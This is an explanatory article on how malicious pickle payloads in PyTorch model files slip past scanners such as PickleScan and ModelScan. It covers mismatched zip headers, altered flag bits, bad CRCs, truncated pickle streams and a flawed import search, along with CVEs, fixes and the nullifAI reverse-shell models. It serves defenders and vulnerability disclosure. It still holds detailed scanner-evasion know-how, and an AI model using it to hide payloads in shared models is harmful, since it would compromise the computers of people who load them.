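# Parser differentials between model file scanners and model loaders

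## What does a scanner read, and what does a loader run?

A developer downloads a trained machine learning model as a file from a public site, often Hugging Face, and calls a library function, the loader, to turn the file into a usable model. In PyTorch, a widely used Python library for training models, the loader is `torch.load`. Many model files contain a pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, and a pickle can run code on the computer that loads it. Python's *pickle*, the official documentation of the format, warns, "Only unpickle data you trust."

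Few people can vouch for every model they try, so hosting sites and companies run scanners, programs that inspect a model file for dangerous content without loading it. The scanner and the loader are separate programs, each with its own parser, the code that turns raw bytes into structure. The two parsers usually agree on what a file means. When they disagree, the loader may run instructions that the scanner never examined, so a clean scan is very weak evidence that the file is safe. This kind of disagreement is called a parser differential.

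### Pickle as a small machine

A pickle holds instructions, called opcodes, whereas a JSON file holds only data. Python rebuilds the saved object by executing the opcodes in order. The comments in Python's source code, in a copy that Chromium hosts, define a pickle as "a program for a virtual pickle machine".

Pickle's virtual machine is very simple. *Reversing Pickles with r2pickledec*, a guide from the security firm Doyensec, counts 68 instructions. Most of them work on a stack, adding objects to the top or taking them off. A second store, the memo, keeps numbered objects so that later instructions can fetch them. *Never a dill moment*, an essay from the security firm Trail of Bits, notes that the machine has no loops, conditions or arithmetic. Python starts at the first instruction, continues until it reaches STOP, and returns whatever is then on top of the stack.

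The documentation of Python's *pickletools*, a module for analysing pickles, shows about the smallest useful example, a pickle of the pair (1, 2). Its six opcodes act only inside the pickle machine. One declares the format version, two push the numbers 1 and 2, one replaces them with a pair, one copies the pair to the memo, and STOP ends the run.

More elaborate objects need help from outside. Pickle saves functions and classes by name only, without their code, so the file has to request them from the Python installation that loads it. One of the objects in Doyensec's example is an ordered dictionary, a harmless container from Python's standard library. Without the version mark and the copies to the memo, a pickle of an empty one comes to six opcodes:

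| Opcode | What Python does | Top of the stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| SHORT_BINUNICODE "collections" | Adds a piece of text | The text "collections" |
| SHORT_BINUNICODE "OrderedDict" | Adds another piece of text | The text "OrderedDict" |
| STACK_GLOBAL | Takes both texts, imports the module `collections` and fetches `OrderedDict` from it | The class `OrderedDict` |
| EMPTY_TUPLE | Adds an empty set of arguments | The empty arguments |
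| REDUCE | Takes the class and the arguments, and calls the class with them | A new, empty ordered dictionary |
| STOP | Ends the run and returns the top object | |

In a pickle, the STACK_GLOBAL opcode imports a function or class, and REDUCE calls it. An older opcode, GLOBAL, also imports, but its argument contains the module name and the object name. STACK_GLOBAL takes those names from the stack, where earlier instructions put them, so a program has to track the stack to determine what a pickle imports.

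By default, the pickle machine does not limit which names a pickle can import. Trail of Bits gives the examples of `exec`, which runs text as Python code, and `os.system`, which runs shell commands. An attacker cannot store a new function in a pickle, but can store its source code as text and have `exec` run it. Even a pickle without REDUCE can do harm, because importing a module runs the code in that module.

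Scanners rely on the fact that such an attack must name what it imports. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, which explains the site's own checks, argues that a malicious pickle always leaves a trace of the import it uses, so reading the opcodes should catch it. That holds if the scanner reads the same opcodes that Python will execute.

### What PyTorch does with a file

A saved PyTorch model, or checkpoint, has been a zip archive by default since version 1.6.0. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) lists the archive's entries. The pickle, `data.pkl`, describes the saved object but leaves out the weights, which are stored in a folder named `data/`, with one file for each block. Two short entries record the format version and the byte order of the machine that saved the file. This layout should make a checkpoint easy to scan, because the only program in it is the small `data.pkl` entry.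 A checkpoint can run to many gigabytes, but nearly all of that is raw numbers that PyTorch copies into memory and never executes.

Before `torch.load` unpickles anything, it has to determine the file's format. In the PyTorch 2.6 source code, it does this by checking the file's contents and ignores the file's name. It first looks for the zip signature in the opening bytes. Python's standard library has a looser test, which accepts the signature anywhere in the file, according to a comment in PyTorch's code. The two tests can therefore give different answers about whether a file is a zip archive.

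If the file passes the zip test, `torch.load` looks for an entry named `constants.pkl`. That entry marks the archive as TorchScript, a separate PyTorch format, which `torch.load` passes to another loader. For any other zip archive, it unpickles `data.pkl` and reads blocks of weights from `data/` as the pickle instructions refer to them. If the file fails the zip test, `torch.load` uses its code for PyTorch's older formats, a tar archive or a bare series of pickles. Since version 2.6, `torch.load` unpickles in weights-only mode by default, which accepts only a short list of imports, but a user can switch this mode off to restore full unpickling.

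### What a scanner does with the same file

*PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025), a report by the software security company JFrog, calls PickleScan the most popular tool for scanning model files. PickleScan is an open-source program by Matthieu Maitre, and the way it reads a checkpoint is typical of these scanners.

The scanner first identifies the file type from the file's name, its content or both. If the file is an archive, the scanner unpacks it. PickleScan does this with Python's standard `zipfile` module, whereas PyTorch has its own zip reader. The scanner then disassembles the pickle with `genops`, a function in `pickletools` that returns each opcode with its argument and position, without executing any of them. The scanner collects the imports from that listing, compares each with a list of known names, and reports the result.

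PickleScan's page on PyPI, the Python package index, shows a scan of a demonstration model named "totally-harmless-model". PickleScan unpacks the checkpoint and finds that `data.pkl` imports `eval`, a built-in function that evaluates text as Python code. It reports one infected file with one dangerous import, without calling `eval`.

Protect AI's ModelScan grew out of PickleScan, adds support for TensorFlow and Keras formats, and ranks its findings from low to critical. Fickling, from Trail of Bits, goes beyond listing opcodes by working through the pickle symbolically. It tracks what each instruction would do to the stack, without calling anything, and prints an equivalent Python program for a person to read.

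Hugging Face checks every file that users upload with ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, and with an import scan built on `genops`. It displays the imports beside the file and highlights suspicious ones. According to an older Hugging Face page, ClamAV does not cover pickle exploits, but Cisco has since announced that ClamAV can detect such risks in common model files. The site also shows results from outside companies' scanners, including Guardian, a commercial scanner by Protect AI, and JFrog's scanner, which aims to raise fewer false alarms, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* pages.

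All of these tools try to predict what a program will do, mostly without running it, and their predictions are limited even for harmless files. For example, PyTorch provides a function that lists the imports in a checkpoint that weights-only mode would refuse. Its documentation says that the function misses types created only during unpickling, as can happen in a checkpoint with arrays from NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work. Even if a user approves every name on the list, the loader may refuse the file because unpickling has produced a NumPy data type that wasn't listed. This delays the user by a few minutes. If a scanner made a similar omission and the loader were unrestricted, the omission would go unnoticed.

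### A precise definition

For a file *f*, let S(*f*) be the instruction streams that the scanner examines, each with the meaning the scanner gives it. Let L(*f*) be the streams that the loader executes, each with the meaning Python gives it. Any difference between the two is a parser differential. The scan is complete when everything in L(*f*) is also in S(*f*):

L(*f*) ⊆ S(*f*)

A scan of a model file *f* is incomplete whenever L(*f*), what the loader runs, contains something that S(*f*), what the scanner reads, lacks, or something that the scanner interpreted differently. The scanner may have opened the wrong entry in an archive, stopped halfway through a stream, or mistaken a block of instructions for data. It may also have read the right instruction but worked out the wrong name for the import.

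To be safe, a scanner must examine every pickle the loader would open, but it can examine others too. Scanning the extra pickles takes some time and may raise a false alarm, but it doesn't make the scanner miss anything. JFrog wrote that PickleScan "must interpret files precisely as PyTorch would", which is stricter than safety requires. A scanner can either match the loader exactly or deliberately read more than the loader does.

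L(*f*) also depends on which loader opens the file. Python's `pickle.load` stops at the first STOP and ignores any bytes after it, while `torch.load`, given one of its older formats, reads several pickles in a row from the same file. It also depends on the user's settings, since weights-only mode blocks instructions that unrestricted mode executes. A clean verdict therefore applies only to a file opened with a particular loader, and a scanner on a public site cannot detect which loader a visitor will use.

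In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) traced calls from the public loading functions of AI libraries down to the pickle module. They found such routes in NumPy, Joblib, PyTorch, TensorFlow/Keras and NeMo. These loaders often open an archive or decompress data before unpickling, and a scanner that accounts for them has to reproduce each of those steps.

The part of a file that a scanner leaves unexamined would be harmless in nearly any honest checkpoint. It becomes dangerous when an attacker knows which part the scanner will miss and puts the payload there. The payload is the part of a malicious file that carries out the attack.

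### Clean verdicts and missing verdicts

An incomplete scan can end in a silent miss or a scan error, and the difference matters a lot to defenders. In a silent miss, the scanner finishes and reports the file as clean, even though the loader would run dangerous code. In a scan error, the scanner stops without a verdict.

Published reports tend to call both of them bypasses. ReversingLabs, a company that analyses malicious software, compared a valid malicious pickle with a broken copy. PickleScan warned about the valid file. For the broken copy, it showed an error and reported no dangerous functions, even though Python would call the dangerous functions in the file before it reached the damage. JFrog's report covers three flaws in PickleScan, all rated critical with a severity score of 9.3. Two of them also produced errors, one when a plain pickle had a file name typical of PyTorch and the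 other when a zip archive contained wrong checksums. PyTorch loaded both kinds of file. JFrog reported the flaws in June 2025, and Maitre fixed them in version 0.0.31 that September.

Whether a scan error lets an attack through depends on how the operator's system handles the scanner's exit codes. PickleScan exits with code 0 if it found no malware, 1 if it found some and 2 if the scan failed. A system that blocks files only on code 1 will admit files whose scans failed, which is called failing open. A system that admits files only on code 0 fails closed, and would block the files in JFrog's two error cases. ModelScan also has a separate code for runs in which it received no supported files, which a carelessly written script could easily treat as a pass.

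Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that a file with neither an "ok" nor an "infected" badge may be waiting for its scan, may be in the middle of it, or may have caused an error. A visitor to the site cannot tell which of these applies.

The operator has no such choice after a silent miss. The scanner exits with code 0, as it does for every clean file, so a policy of failing closed does not help.

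### The other way past a scanner

A scanner can also read a malicious file correctly and still pass it. Most scanners check imports against a blocklist of forbidden names, so a dangerous function that is missing from the list gets through. This is not a parser differential, because the scanner and the loader read the same instructions and the same name.

Two entries in the public CVE catalogue of software flaws show the pattern. In CVE-2025-1716, PickleScan's blocklist lacked `pip`, Python's package installer. In CVE-2025-10157, the third flaw in JFrog's report, the list contained the module `asyncio`, but PickleScan compared exact module names, so it rated an import from one of the module's submodules as merely "suspicious". PickleScan gives this middle rating to functions it does not recognise. Liu and colleagues criticise the rating for leaving the decision to users, who often lack the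 expertise to make it.

Liu and colleagues make the same distinction. Parser differentials belong to what they call the "model loading surface", which covers the routes by which a file reaches the pickle machine and includes files that crash a scanner on the way. Blocklist gaps belong to their "risky function surface", which covers the functions a pickle can call once it gets there.

Adding one line can close a gap in a blocklist, as in the patch reproduced in Corgea's *Picklescan Bypasses Unsafe Globals Check using pty.spawn*. But Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) argues that a complete blocklist would have to cover virtually every Python library. To demonstrate the problem, the firm uploaded a malicious pickle to a test repository on Hugging Face, and the scanners there did not flag it. The firm did not disclose which import the pickle used.

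Fickling's newer scanner therefore uses an allowlist, which permits a fixed set of imports and blocks all others. Trail of Bits built it from the imports in 3,000 pickle files from popular Hugging Face repositories. JFrog objects that strict allowlists slow developers down and tempt them to turn the check off, and Liu and colleagues expect many false alarms because each library needs different functions. In Trail of Bits' own benchmark, however, Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the clean ones.

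Those figures do not establish how well Fickling handles parser differentials. Trail of Bits made the malicious files by injecting payloads into ordinary pickles from the clean set, so the benchmark mainly measured the quality of the allowlist. An allowlist can block an unfamiliar import only if the scanner finds it, so it cannot block one in a stream that the scanner never opened.

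## Why do damaged zip archives stop scanners but still load?

A scanner must extract `data.pkl` from a checkpoint before it can list the pickle's opcodes. In 2025, security researchers published three flaws in PickleScan that stopped it from extracting the file. Each time, Python's `zipfile` module found a fault in the archive and raised an exception. PickleScan ended the scan without a result, while PyTorch opened the same archive with its own zip reader and loaded the model.

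The pickles themselves did not need to be disguised. In one published demonstration, the payload calls `os.system` directly, which PickleScan would have flagged in an undamaged archive.

### Each entry has two descriptions

A zip archive stores its entries one after another, with a local header just before each entry's data to describe that entry. The central directory, an index near the end of the archive, describes every entry again and gives the position of its local header. A short end record follows, giving the position of the index and the number of entries in it.

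The duplication lets a program write an archive in one pass, adding entries as they come and the index last. A program reading the archive can then use the index to go directly to the entry it needs. PyTorch, for example, can find `data.pkl` in a checkpoint of many gigabytes without reading through the weights.

The main fields appear in the source code of miniz, a small C library that PyTorch uses, and Python's `zipfile`, both of which write zip archives. The miniz source is from a copy hosted by CTAN, an archive of typesetting software, and the `zipfile` source is from a copy hosted by the compiler project LLVM.

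| Field | Local header | Central directory | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Yes | Yes | Identifies the entry |
| Flag bits | Yes | Yes | Yes-or-no settings, such as whether the data is encrypted |
| CRC | Yes | Yes | Reveals damage to the data |
| Sizes | Yes | Yes | Give the length of the data before and after compression |
| Version needed | Yes | Yes | Tells the reader which zip features it must support |
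| Disk number | No | Yes | Locates the entry in an archive split across several disks |
| Position of the local header | No | Yes | Leads from the index to the entry |

An entry's local header and its central directory record can differ in a legitimate archive. When miniz writes an entry, it puts zeros in the local header for the CRC and the sizes. A flag bit marks these values as missing, and the real ones follow the data and appear again in the central directory. A reader that required the two records to match would reject such archives, so its checks must account for the differences the format allows.

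The flag bits affect how a reader should treat the data. For example, a reader that overlooked a genuine encryption flag would mistake encrypted bytes for the entry's content.

The CRC is a four-byte number calculated from the uncompressed content. A program reading the archive can recalculate it and compare the result with the stored number. This catches most accidental damage, such as from a bad download or a failing disk, so a mismatch is poor evidence of an attack. Anyone who deliberately alters the content can also calculate a new CRC, so a correct one is no evidence that a model is safe.

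### Two readers with different jobs

Python's `zipfile` is a general-purpose module, and it checks an archive in three stages:

1. When it opens the archive, it finds the end record and reads the central directory, checking the structure of both.
2. When it opens an entry, it goes to the local header, compares the name there with the name in the central directory, and checks for flags that it cannot handle.
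3. As it reads the entry's data, it calculates the CRC, and at the end it compares the result with the stored value.

A failed check at any stage raises an exception. These checks make sense for a program that extracts files. If the two names differ, for instance, the index may point to the wrong entry, and the user would want to know.

Debian's *inline_container.cc*, a copy of the PyTorch 2.6 source file that contains PyTorch's reader, shows how the reader works. It loads the central directory and takes the name of the archive's main folder from the first entry. It requires an entry with the format version and refuses versions that are too old or too new. After that, it extracts only what the loader requests. For `data.pkl`, it looks up the full name in the central directory, allocates memory for the entry size listed there, and uses miniz to extract the data into that memory.

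After most of these steps, PyTorch checks whether miniz has reported an error, and stops if it has. PyTorch still loads the damaged archives described below because miniz reports no error for the entries that PyTorch requests.

Sonatype, the software security company that found two of the three flaws, describes PyTorch's zip reader as "more forgiving" than Python's `zipfile`. That is true of these faults, but PyTorch rejects some archives that `zipfile` would open, such as one that has no version entry or whose first entry is outside any folder.

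Switching a scanner to miniz would not be enough to reproduce PyTorch's behaviour either, because PyTorch uses its own modified copy of the library. The Linux distribution PantherX publishes a patch containing modifications from that copy.

PickleScan also opens every entry that might be a pickle, including ones that PyTorch would never open. Before the fixes, one unreadable entry could end the scan of the whole archive.

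### A name that differs

In the first flaw, an archive's central directory lists `data.pkl` under its normal name, but the local header gives a different name. Sonatype's *CVE-2025-1944* credits the discovery to Trevor Madge, an engineer at the company.

PickleScan used the `zipfile` module to open `data.pkl`. The module found the entry in the central directory, followed it to the local header, and compared the filenames in the two places. They did not match, so the module raised a `BadZipFile` exception, and PickleScan crashed before reading any of the pickle.

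PyTorch found the same entry in the same index and needed only the starting position of the data to extract it. A function in Debian's copy of the code calculates this by taking the position of the local header and adding the header's fixed length, the length of the name and the length of an optional extra field. The calculation doesn't use the text of the name, so PyTorch read an intact `data.pkl` and executed it.

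GitLab's *CVE-2025-1944* (2025) dates the public advisory to 10 March 2025. PickleScan 0.0.23 contains the fix.

### Altered flag bits

Madge also found the second flaw, which Sonatype's *CVE-2025-1945* describes. It involves three flag bits that, according to the miniz documentation, mark an entry as encrypted, strongly encrypted, or compressed patch data (changes to apply to another file). Python's `zipfile` needs a password for the first kind and does not support the other two. If someone sets one of these flags on an ordinary entry, `zipfile` raises an exception, even though the data is readable.

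Sonatype tested an archive with one added entry that had an altered flag, leaving `data.pkl` and the other original entries unchanged. The added entry held a few words of placeholder text and was not a valid pickle. PickleScan failed on the archive, while `torch.load` returned the original model. Sonatype writes that `torch.load` ignores the altered flags, but the test doesn't show whether it would load a model whose original entries had altered flags.

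In this test, `data.pkl` was intact, and `zipfile` could have extracted it. PickleScan produced no result for it because the exception from the added entry ended the scan. PyTorch requested `data.pkl` by name and did not need to open the added entry, so the test does not show whether PyTorch would load a `data.pkl` whose own flag had been altered.

The narrower result is still serious, because a fault elsewhere in the archive would have kept the scanner from examining a payload in a normal `data.pkl`. In the notation of the previous section, S(*f*) was empty, although the scanner could read everything in L(*f*).

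The demonstration ran with weights-only mode off. With it on, the scanner would fail the same way, but the loader would refuse an import such as `os.system`.

GCVE's *CVE-2025-1945* (2025), a copy of the flaw's CVE entry, shows that Sonatype reserved the number on 4 March 2025 and published the record on 10 March. PickleScan 0.0.23 fixed this flaw too. Safety's *Picklescan*, which reproduces the program's changelog, links both fixes to the same code change.

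### A wrong CRC

JFrog reported the third flaw, CVE-2025-10156, on 29 June 2025. This time the names matched and the flags were normal, so `zipfile` opened `data.pkl` and began to read it. At the end of the data, it found that the calculated CRC differed from the stored one and raised an exception. By then it had decompressed the entire entry, but it never returned the final portion to PickleScan, and for a small pickle that portion can be all of the data.

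PyTorch extracted the same data without checking its CRC. OSV's *GHSA-mjqp-26hc-grxg* (2025), an advisory in an open database of software flaws, suggests that this might depend on how PyTorch is configured. But JFrog traced the behaviour to an option in PyTorch's build files that leaves miniz's CRC check out of every build. Because the check is left out at compile time, users cannot turn it back on with a setting.

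*Fix some bugs with zipfile serialization*, a change by the PyTorch developer davidriazati, switched off the CRC check in about 2020 because miniz had reported a wrong CRC in a file that the standard tools `zipinfo` and `unzip` accepted. A companion change made zip PyTorch's default format, so this difference between PyTorch and `zipfile` is about as old as the zip checkpoint.

Harmless checkpoints can also have wrong CRCs. PyTorch has a setting that saves a model without calculating them. According to PyTorch's documentation, unzipping such a file may fail or produce a warning, but `torch.load` can still load it.

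OSV's advisory uses the example of `jina-embeddings-v2-base-en`, a text-embedding model that Jina AI distributes through Hugging Face. The model's PyTorch file contained a bad CRC. PickleScan showed an error and returned no results, both on the reporter's computer and on Hugging Face. The advisory does not suggest that the model is malicious.

JFrog also tested a model already known to contain a malicious payload. After JFrog erased the stored CRCs of all 33 entries, PickleScan could no longer complete the scan.

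Every PickleScan version before 0.0.31 has this flaw. Sources give different dates for it because they record different events. According to JFrog's timeline, version 0.0.31 fixed the flaw on 2 September 2025. GitLab's *CVE-2025-10156* (2025) gives 10 September, when GitHub published its advisory. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-152* (2025), a separate record for Python packages, is dated 17 September. JFrog published its article that December.

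The severity scores vary even more. Sonatype rated both the name flaw and the flag flaw 5.3 out of 10, or medium. The US National Vulnerability Database scored the flag flaw 9.8, as GCVE's record shows, and JFrog's CRC flaw received 9.3. All three flaws have much the same effect, since each makes PickleScan fail on a file that PyTorch can load. Sonatype's score reflects only limited harm, while the higher scores reflect a complete compromise of the computer. The higher scores fit a system that loads the file even though the scan failed, and the lower score is right if the system blocks it.

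### PickleScan's relaxed reader

Sonatype recommended a more tolerant zip parser, and PickleScan 0.0.23 introduced one. According to an analysis by the security company Miggo, PickleScan replaced Python's `ZipFile` class with its own `RelaxedZipFile`.

The new class inherits most of its behaviour from `ZipFile`, including the code that reads the central directory, but replaces the function that opens an entry. OSV's advisory reproduces part of the new function, which checks that the local header is complete and begins with the right signature. The function then reads past the name and the extra field without comparing them with anything, and it no longer rejects an entry because of its flag bits. This is close to what PyTorch does with a local header, and it fixed both of Sonatype's flaws.

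PickleScan's relaxed reader did not fix the CRC flaw, because `zipfile` checks the CRC in a different place. PickleScan had removed the name and flag checks by replacing the function that opens an entry. The CRC check is in `ZipExtFile`, a separate object that delivers the data after the entry is open. Miggo explains in its analysis of the later fix that the relaxed reader still returned a standard `ZipExtFile`, which included the CRC check.

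The advisory proposed a small fix in which the relaxed reader deletes the expected CRC before it returns the object. `ZipExtFile` then has no expected value to check against, so PickleScan can read the pickle to the end, as PyTorch does. Version 0.0.31 changed the function that the advisory proposed to fix.

The first fix had removed the two checks that Sonatype's reports exposed. Comparing every check in `zipfile` with PyTorch's behaviour would probably have revealed the CRC check as well, since PyTorch's build files had disabled it for years. The flaw remained in every release from 0.0.23 to 0.0.30.

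When an entry really is encrypted, a scanner that ignores the encryption flag reads meaningless bytes and can't detect anything in them. PickleScan's next release, 0.0.24, changed how it handles password-protected archives. According to the changelog on Safety's page, scans of these archives now "degrade gracefully", but the changelog doesn't specify what verdict they receive.

### Six more exceptions in `zipfile`

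`zipfile` can also stop at points other than the name, flag and CRC checks. Liu and colleagues searched for these with PickleCloak, their analysis framework. They listed the points where a scanner, or a library it uses, raises an exception. For each one, they made a test file to trigger it and checked whether the AI library could still load the file and run its payload. Six of the nine usable exceptions they found came from `zipfile`.

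The six involve fields in three parts of the archive:

| Part of the archive | Kind of field involved | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| End of the archive | The marker of the end record; the disk number | 2 |
| Central directory | The signature of an index entry; the extra field; the version needed | 3 |
| Entry | The length of `data.pkl` | 1 |

Some of these fields matter little to a modern checkpoint. The disk number, for example, dates from a time when people split large archives across several disks. According to *zipfile*, Chromium's copy of the Python module's documentation, the module does not handle multi-part archives, so it is reasonable for `zipfile` to stop when the disk number points to another part. PyTorch loaded Liu and colleagues' test file anyway.

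Liu and colleagues ran PickleScan 0.0.26, ModelScan 0.8.5, Hugging Face's pickle scanner and Protect AI's online scanner on the six test files. None of the scanners handled any of the files. PickleScan 0.0.26 already had the relaxed reader, which evidently did not cover these cases.

The design of the relaxed reader explains most of this result. At the first stage, while opening the archive, `zipfile` raises the five exceptions that involve the end record or the central directory. PickleScan had replaced the function for the second stage, which the program never reaches. The proposed fix for the CRC flaw changes the same function, so it would not help with these five.

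PickleScan 0.0.31 probably removed the sixth exception, for a wrong length, when it disabled the CRC comparison. Liu and colleagues give the line of `zipfile` that raises this exception, and in the version of Python they used, that line appears to be part of the comparison. This would make sense, because a reader that takes the wrong number of bytes will usually calculate the wrong CRC.

The current status of the other five is unclear. Liu and colleagues report that Protect AI upgraded its online scanner after some of their disclosures, but their examples are nested archives, compressed Joblib files and gaps in the blocklist, not the zip exceptions. More than 40 of their reports were still awaiting review when they wrote. A current scanner may therefore still be unable to read some zip archives that PyTorch can.

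### Errors are more common than clean verdicts

All three published flaws cause a scan error, although the advisories often describe the payload as "undetected". Liu and colleagues also describe their zip exceptions as ways to crash a scanner.

A system that fails closed, as JFrog recommends, would have stopped the demonstration files for all three flaws. It would also have blocked the Jina model, whose only known fault was a bad checksum.

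Failing closed works only if the error reaches the program that makes the decision. JFrog's test script, which calls PickleScan from Python, first checks whether PickleScan reported an error and stops if it did. Otherwise, it prints "File appears safe" if the number of infected files is zero. A failed scan returns no findings, so without the first check the script could approve a file that PickleScan had been unable to read.

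A fix inside the scanner can create the same problem. Sonatype suggested that PickleScan log a warning about a malformed archive and try to extract the valid files instead of crashing. This helps when the damaged entry is harmless and the payload is in one that the scanner can still read. But if the payload is in the skipped entry, the remaining entries may all be clean. The scanner must therefore still exit with an error code when it skips an entry, or it could pass a malicious archive that previously caused a scan error.

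## Why do scanners miss pickle instructions that Python runs?

A scanner that has extracted a pickle from a checkpoint can still misjudge it. Python executes each opcode as soon as it reads it, whereas the scanner works from a listing of the opcodes and has to infer what Python would do with them. Researchers have found scanners that discarded the listing because of damage near its end, scanners that looked for an import's name in the wrong range, and one that failed to track a function call.

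### The nullifAI models

On 20 January 2025, ReversingLabs reported two malicious models to Hugging Face, whose scanners had not marked either as unsafe. The models came from different accounts. One model was named `ballr7`, and the other's name was all zeros. ReversingLabs called the technique nullifAI because it got around the AI community's existing protections.

Both pickles begin with the payload. According to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub*, the payload checks whether the computer runs Windows, Linux or a system with the Mach kernel, such as macOS. It then opens a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's through which the attacker can send commands. Shortly after the payload, each pickle becomes invalid, so Python cannot finish rebuilding the object, but the reverse shell is already open. The user sees an error message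 instead of a model and could easily blame a bad download.

The files were also compressed as 7z archives instead of zip archives. PickleScan did not yet support 7z, and ReversingLabs considers this the likely reason that the scanner did not flag the models.

`torch.load` cannot open a 7z archive either, so passing one of these files straight to it would have raised an error without running the payload. For that call, L(*f*), the instructions that the loader runs, was empty, and PickleScan missed nothing. The payload could run only after someone had unpacked the archive with another program and loaded the contents, so the parser differential affected people who did that.

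The 7z compression alone would probably have stopped PickleScan from scanning the pickles, so hiding them on Hugging Face did not require a broken stream. ReversingLabs treats the broken stream as part of the technique, but it could also have been an accident.

Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of the report. Help Net Security estimates from screenshots of the deleted repositories that the models had gone unnoticed for more than eight months.

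Nobody has established who uploaded the models. ReversingLabs thought they looked like a proof of concept, since neither imitated a popular model. Help Net Security notes that the name `ballr7` resembles the names of malicious models JFrog had found earlier, and that there are signs researchers made them. But JFrog's researchers pointed out that a researcher's payload usually demonstrates a flaw without causing harm, whereas these models opened a working reverse shell.

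ReversingLabs' commercial product, Spectra Assure, did flag the files. It unpacked them and found Python code that could run commands, start processes and open network connections. The company has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because the payload was at the start of an otherwise readable pickle.

### A valid pickle and a broken copy

A broken stream alone can stop PickleScan. ReversingLabs compared a valid pickle with a broken copy that differed by one byte just before the end. Both carried a payload that creates a text file. PickleScan's scan of the broken copy ended in an error. Python also stopped with an error when it reached the damage, but by then the payload had already created the text file.

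ReversingLabs attributes the difference to the order in which the two programs worked. PickleScan first validated the whole pickle and looked for dangerous functions only if the pickle passed. Python doesn't validate a pickle before running it, so it ran every instruction that came before the damaged part of the file.

The same thing happens with a harmless pickle. Suppose that one creates an empty ordered dictionary and has some damage just before STOP:

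| Part of the stream | Python | Scanner that requires a valid stream | Scanner that keeps its findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| STACK_GLOBAL | Imports `OrderedDict` | Continues validating | Records the import |
| EMPTY_TUPLE and REDUCE | Creates the dictionary | Continues validating | Continues reading |
| Damage | Stops with an error | Stops with an error and no findings | Stops with an error and reports the import |

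The scanner in the third column could have read every instruction that Python executed. It had no findings only because the file failed a check that the scanner runs before it searches for imports.

### Reporting the findings and the error

The remedy is to report whatever the scanner found before the error, along with the error itself. This requires no new parser, because `genops` yields opcodes one at a time and has already yielded the earlier ones when it reaches the error.

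Hugging Face changed PickleScan to identify threats in broken pickles. Neither ReversingLabs nor Help Net Security gives the version number, but it is most likely 0.0.19, which was released on 29 January 2025, nine days after the report, according to the package index piwheels. The next version, 0.0.20, added support for 7z files, according to Safety's copy of the changelog. PickleScan therefore now opens archives that `torch.load` cannot, which protects people who unpack a file before loading it.

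Keeping the findings from before a parsing error solves only part of the problem. If the scanner found nothing dangerous before the error, it still cannot report the file as clean. Python also stops if the stream is damaged at that point, and runs nothing after it. But if Python accepts the input that stopped the scanner, it may run a payload later in the stream.

PyPI's *Standalone pickle security scanner extracted from ModelAudit* describes a tool whose report has separate fields for the status of the scan (complete, inconclusive or error) and the verdict. The verdict can be "clean" only if the scan was complete and had no findings. The tool also limits how much data it inspects, for example to 2 MiB for each decoded pickle inside another, and adds a notice to the report when it reaches such a limit. A script that reads the verdict will therefore not treat a file as clean just because the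 list of findings is empty.

ModelScan still had a similar weakness after PickleScan had changed. Liu and colleagues found that ModelScan raised an exception and stopped scanning when a file contained an opcode it did not recognise. Python also rejects unknown opcodes, but the payload in their test file still ran, presumably because it came before the unknown opcode, as in the nullifAI models. Liu and colleagues list the exception as specific to ModelScan. They tested PickleScan 0.0.26, from April 2025, which would already have contained the change for broken pickles.

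### An import with half a name

A scanner can also stop at a stream that Python accepts. One such flaw involved STACK_GLOBAL, the opcode that takes an import's two names from the stack.

A scanner could simulate every earlier instruction to work out which names are on the stack at that point. PickleScan and ModelScan instead search backwards through the listing from STACK_GLOBAL for the two names. This works for pickles that Python writes in the normal way, because the instructions that supply the names come shortly before STACK_GLOBAL.

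Liu and colleagues found that the search skipped the first instruction in the stream. If that instruction contained one of the names, the scanner found only the other. The code expected two names, so it raised an exception and ended the scan. Python takes the names from its stack, no matter how early they were put there, so it went ahead with the import.

The pickle of an empty ordered dictionary is again a harmless example. In modern versions of the format, it normally starts with an opcode that declares the version, and the names "collections" and "OrderedDict" come later, so the old search could skip the first instruction without missing either name. But Python does not require the version opcode. Without it, the instruction containing "collections" comes first, and the old search would have returned only "OrderedDict".

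Normal files would therefore never have exposed the mistake, which was present in every PickleScan version before 0.0.27. According to GitLab's *GHSA-9gvj-pp9x-gcfr* (2025), the advisory dates from 12 August 2025 and the flaw also affected ModelScan and Hugging Face's online scanner. The fix extends the search by one position.

The CVE record appeared on 17 June 2026, ten months after the fix, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-71325* (2026). Until then, a company that tracked only CVE numbers could have kept using a vulnerable version without a warning.

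Even with the corrected range, the shortcut did not simulate the stack. PickleScan's developers have extended it case by case. According to Safety's copy of the changelog, version 0.0.8 added support for values that the pickle fetches from its memo, 0.0.10 added the instructions that put values there, and 0.0.12 added INST, an old opcode that imports a class and calls it in one step. piwheels dates these three releases to between February and September 2023.

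The changelog does not describe how PickleScan handled INST before then. If it skipped the opcode, an import made with INST would have been missing from its list, and the scan could have missed a threat without reporting an error.

### A number that PyTorch calculates

In PyTorch's older format, the first pickle in the file contains the magic number, a fixed 24-digit integer that identifies the file as a PyTorch model. PyTorch checks this number before it loads anything else. PickleScan checked it too, but obtained it in a different way.

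PickleScan used `genops` to list the opcodes in the first pickle and looked for one that contained an integer. PyTorch unpickled that pickle and compared the resulting object with the expected number. The two methods agree if the integer is written out in the pickle, as it is in every file that unmodified PyTorch saves.

A pickle can also call a function that returns the same integer. GitLab's *GHSA-97f8-7cmv-76j2* (2026) explains that PickleScan then found no integer in the listing and classified the file as an invalid PyTorch model. PyTorch made the call, received the correct number, and loaded the file.

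OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2873* (2026) reproduces PickleScan's output for such a file. An error message reports an invalid magic number, and the summary below it lists zero scanned files, zero infected files and zero dangerous imports. The last two figures would be the same after a clean scan, so only the error and the count of scanned files show that PickleScan examined nothing.

The demonstration loaded the file with weights-only mode off. With it on, PyTorch would have refused the call.

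PickleScan's check was a reasonable way to recognise a file type, but PickleScan should not have abandoned the scan because of it. If it had scanned the first pickle like any other, it would have detected the attack there, because that pickle has to import a function to return the number, and the function in the advisory's example is on PickleScan's blocklist.

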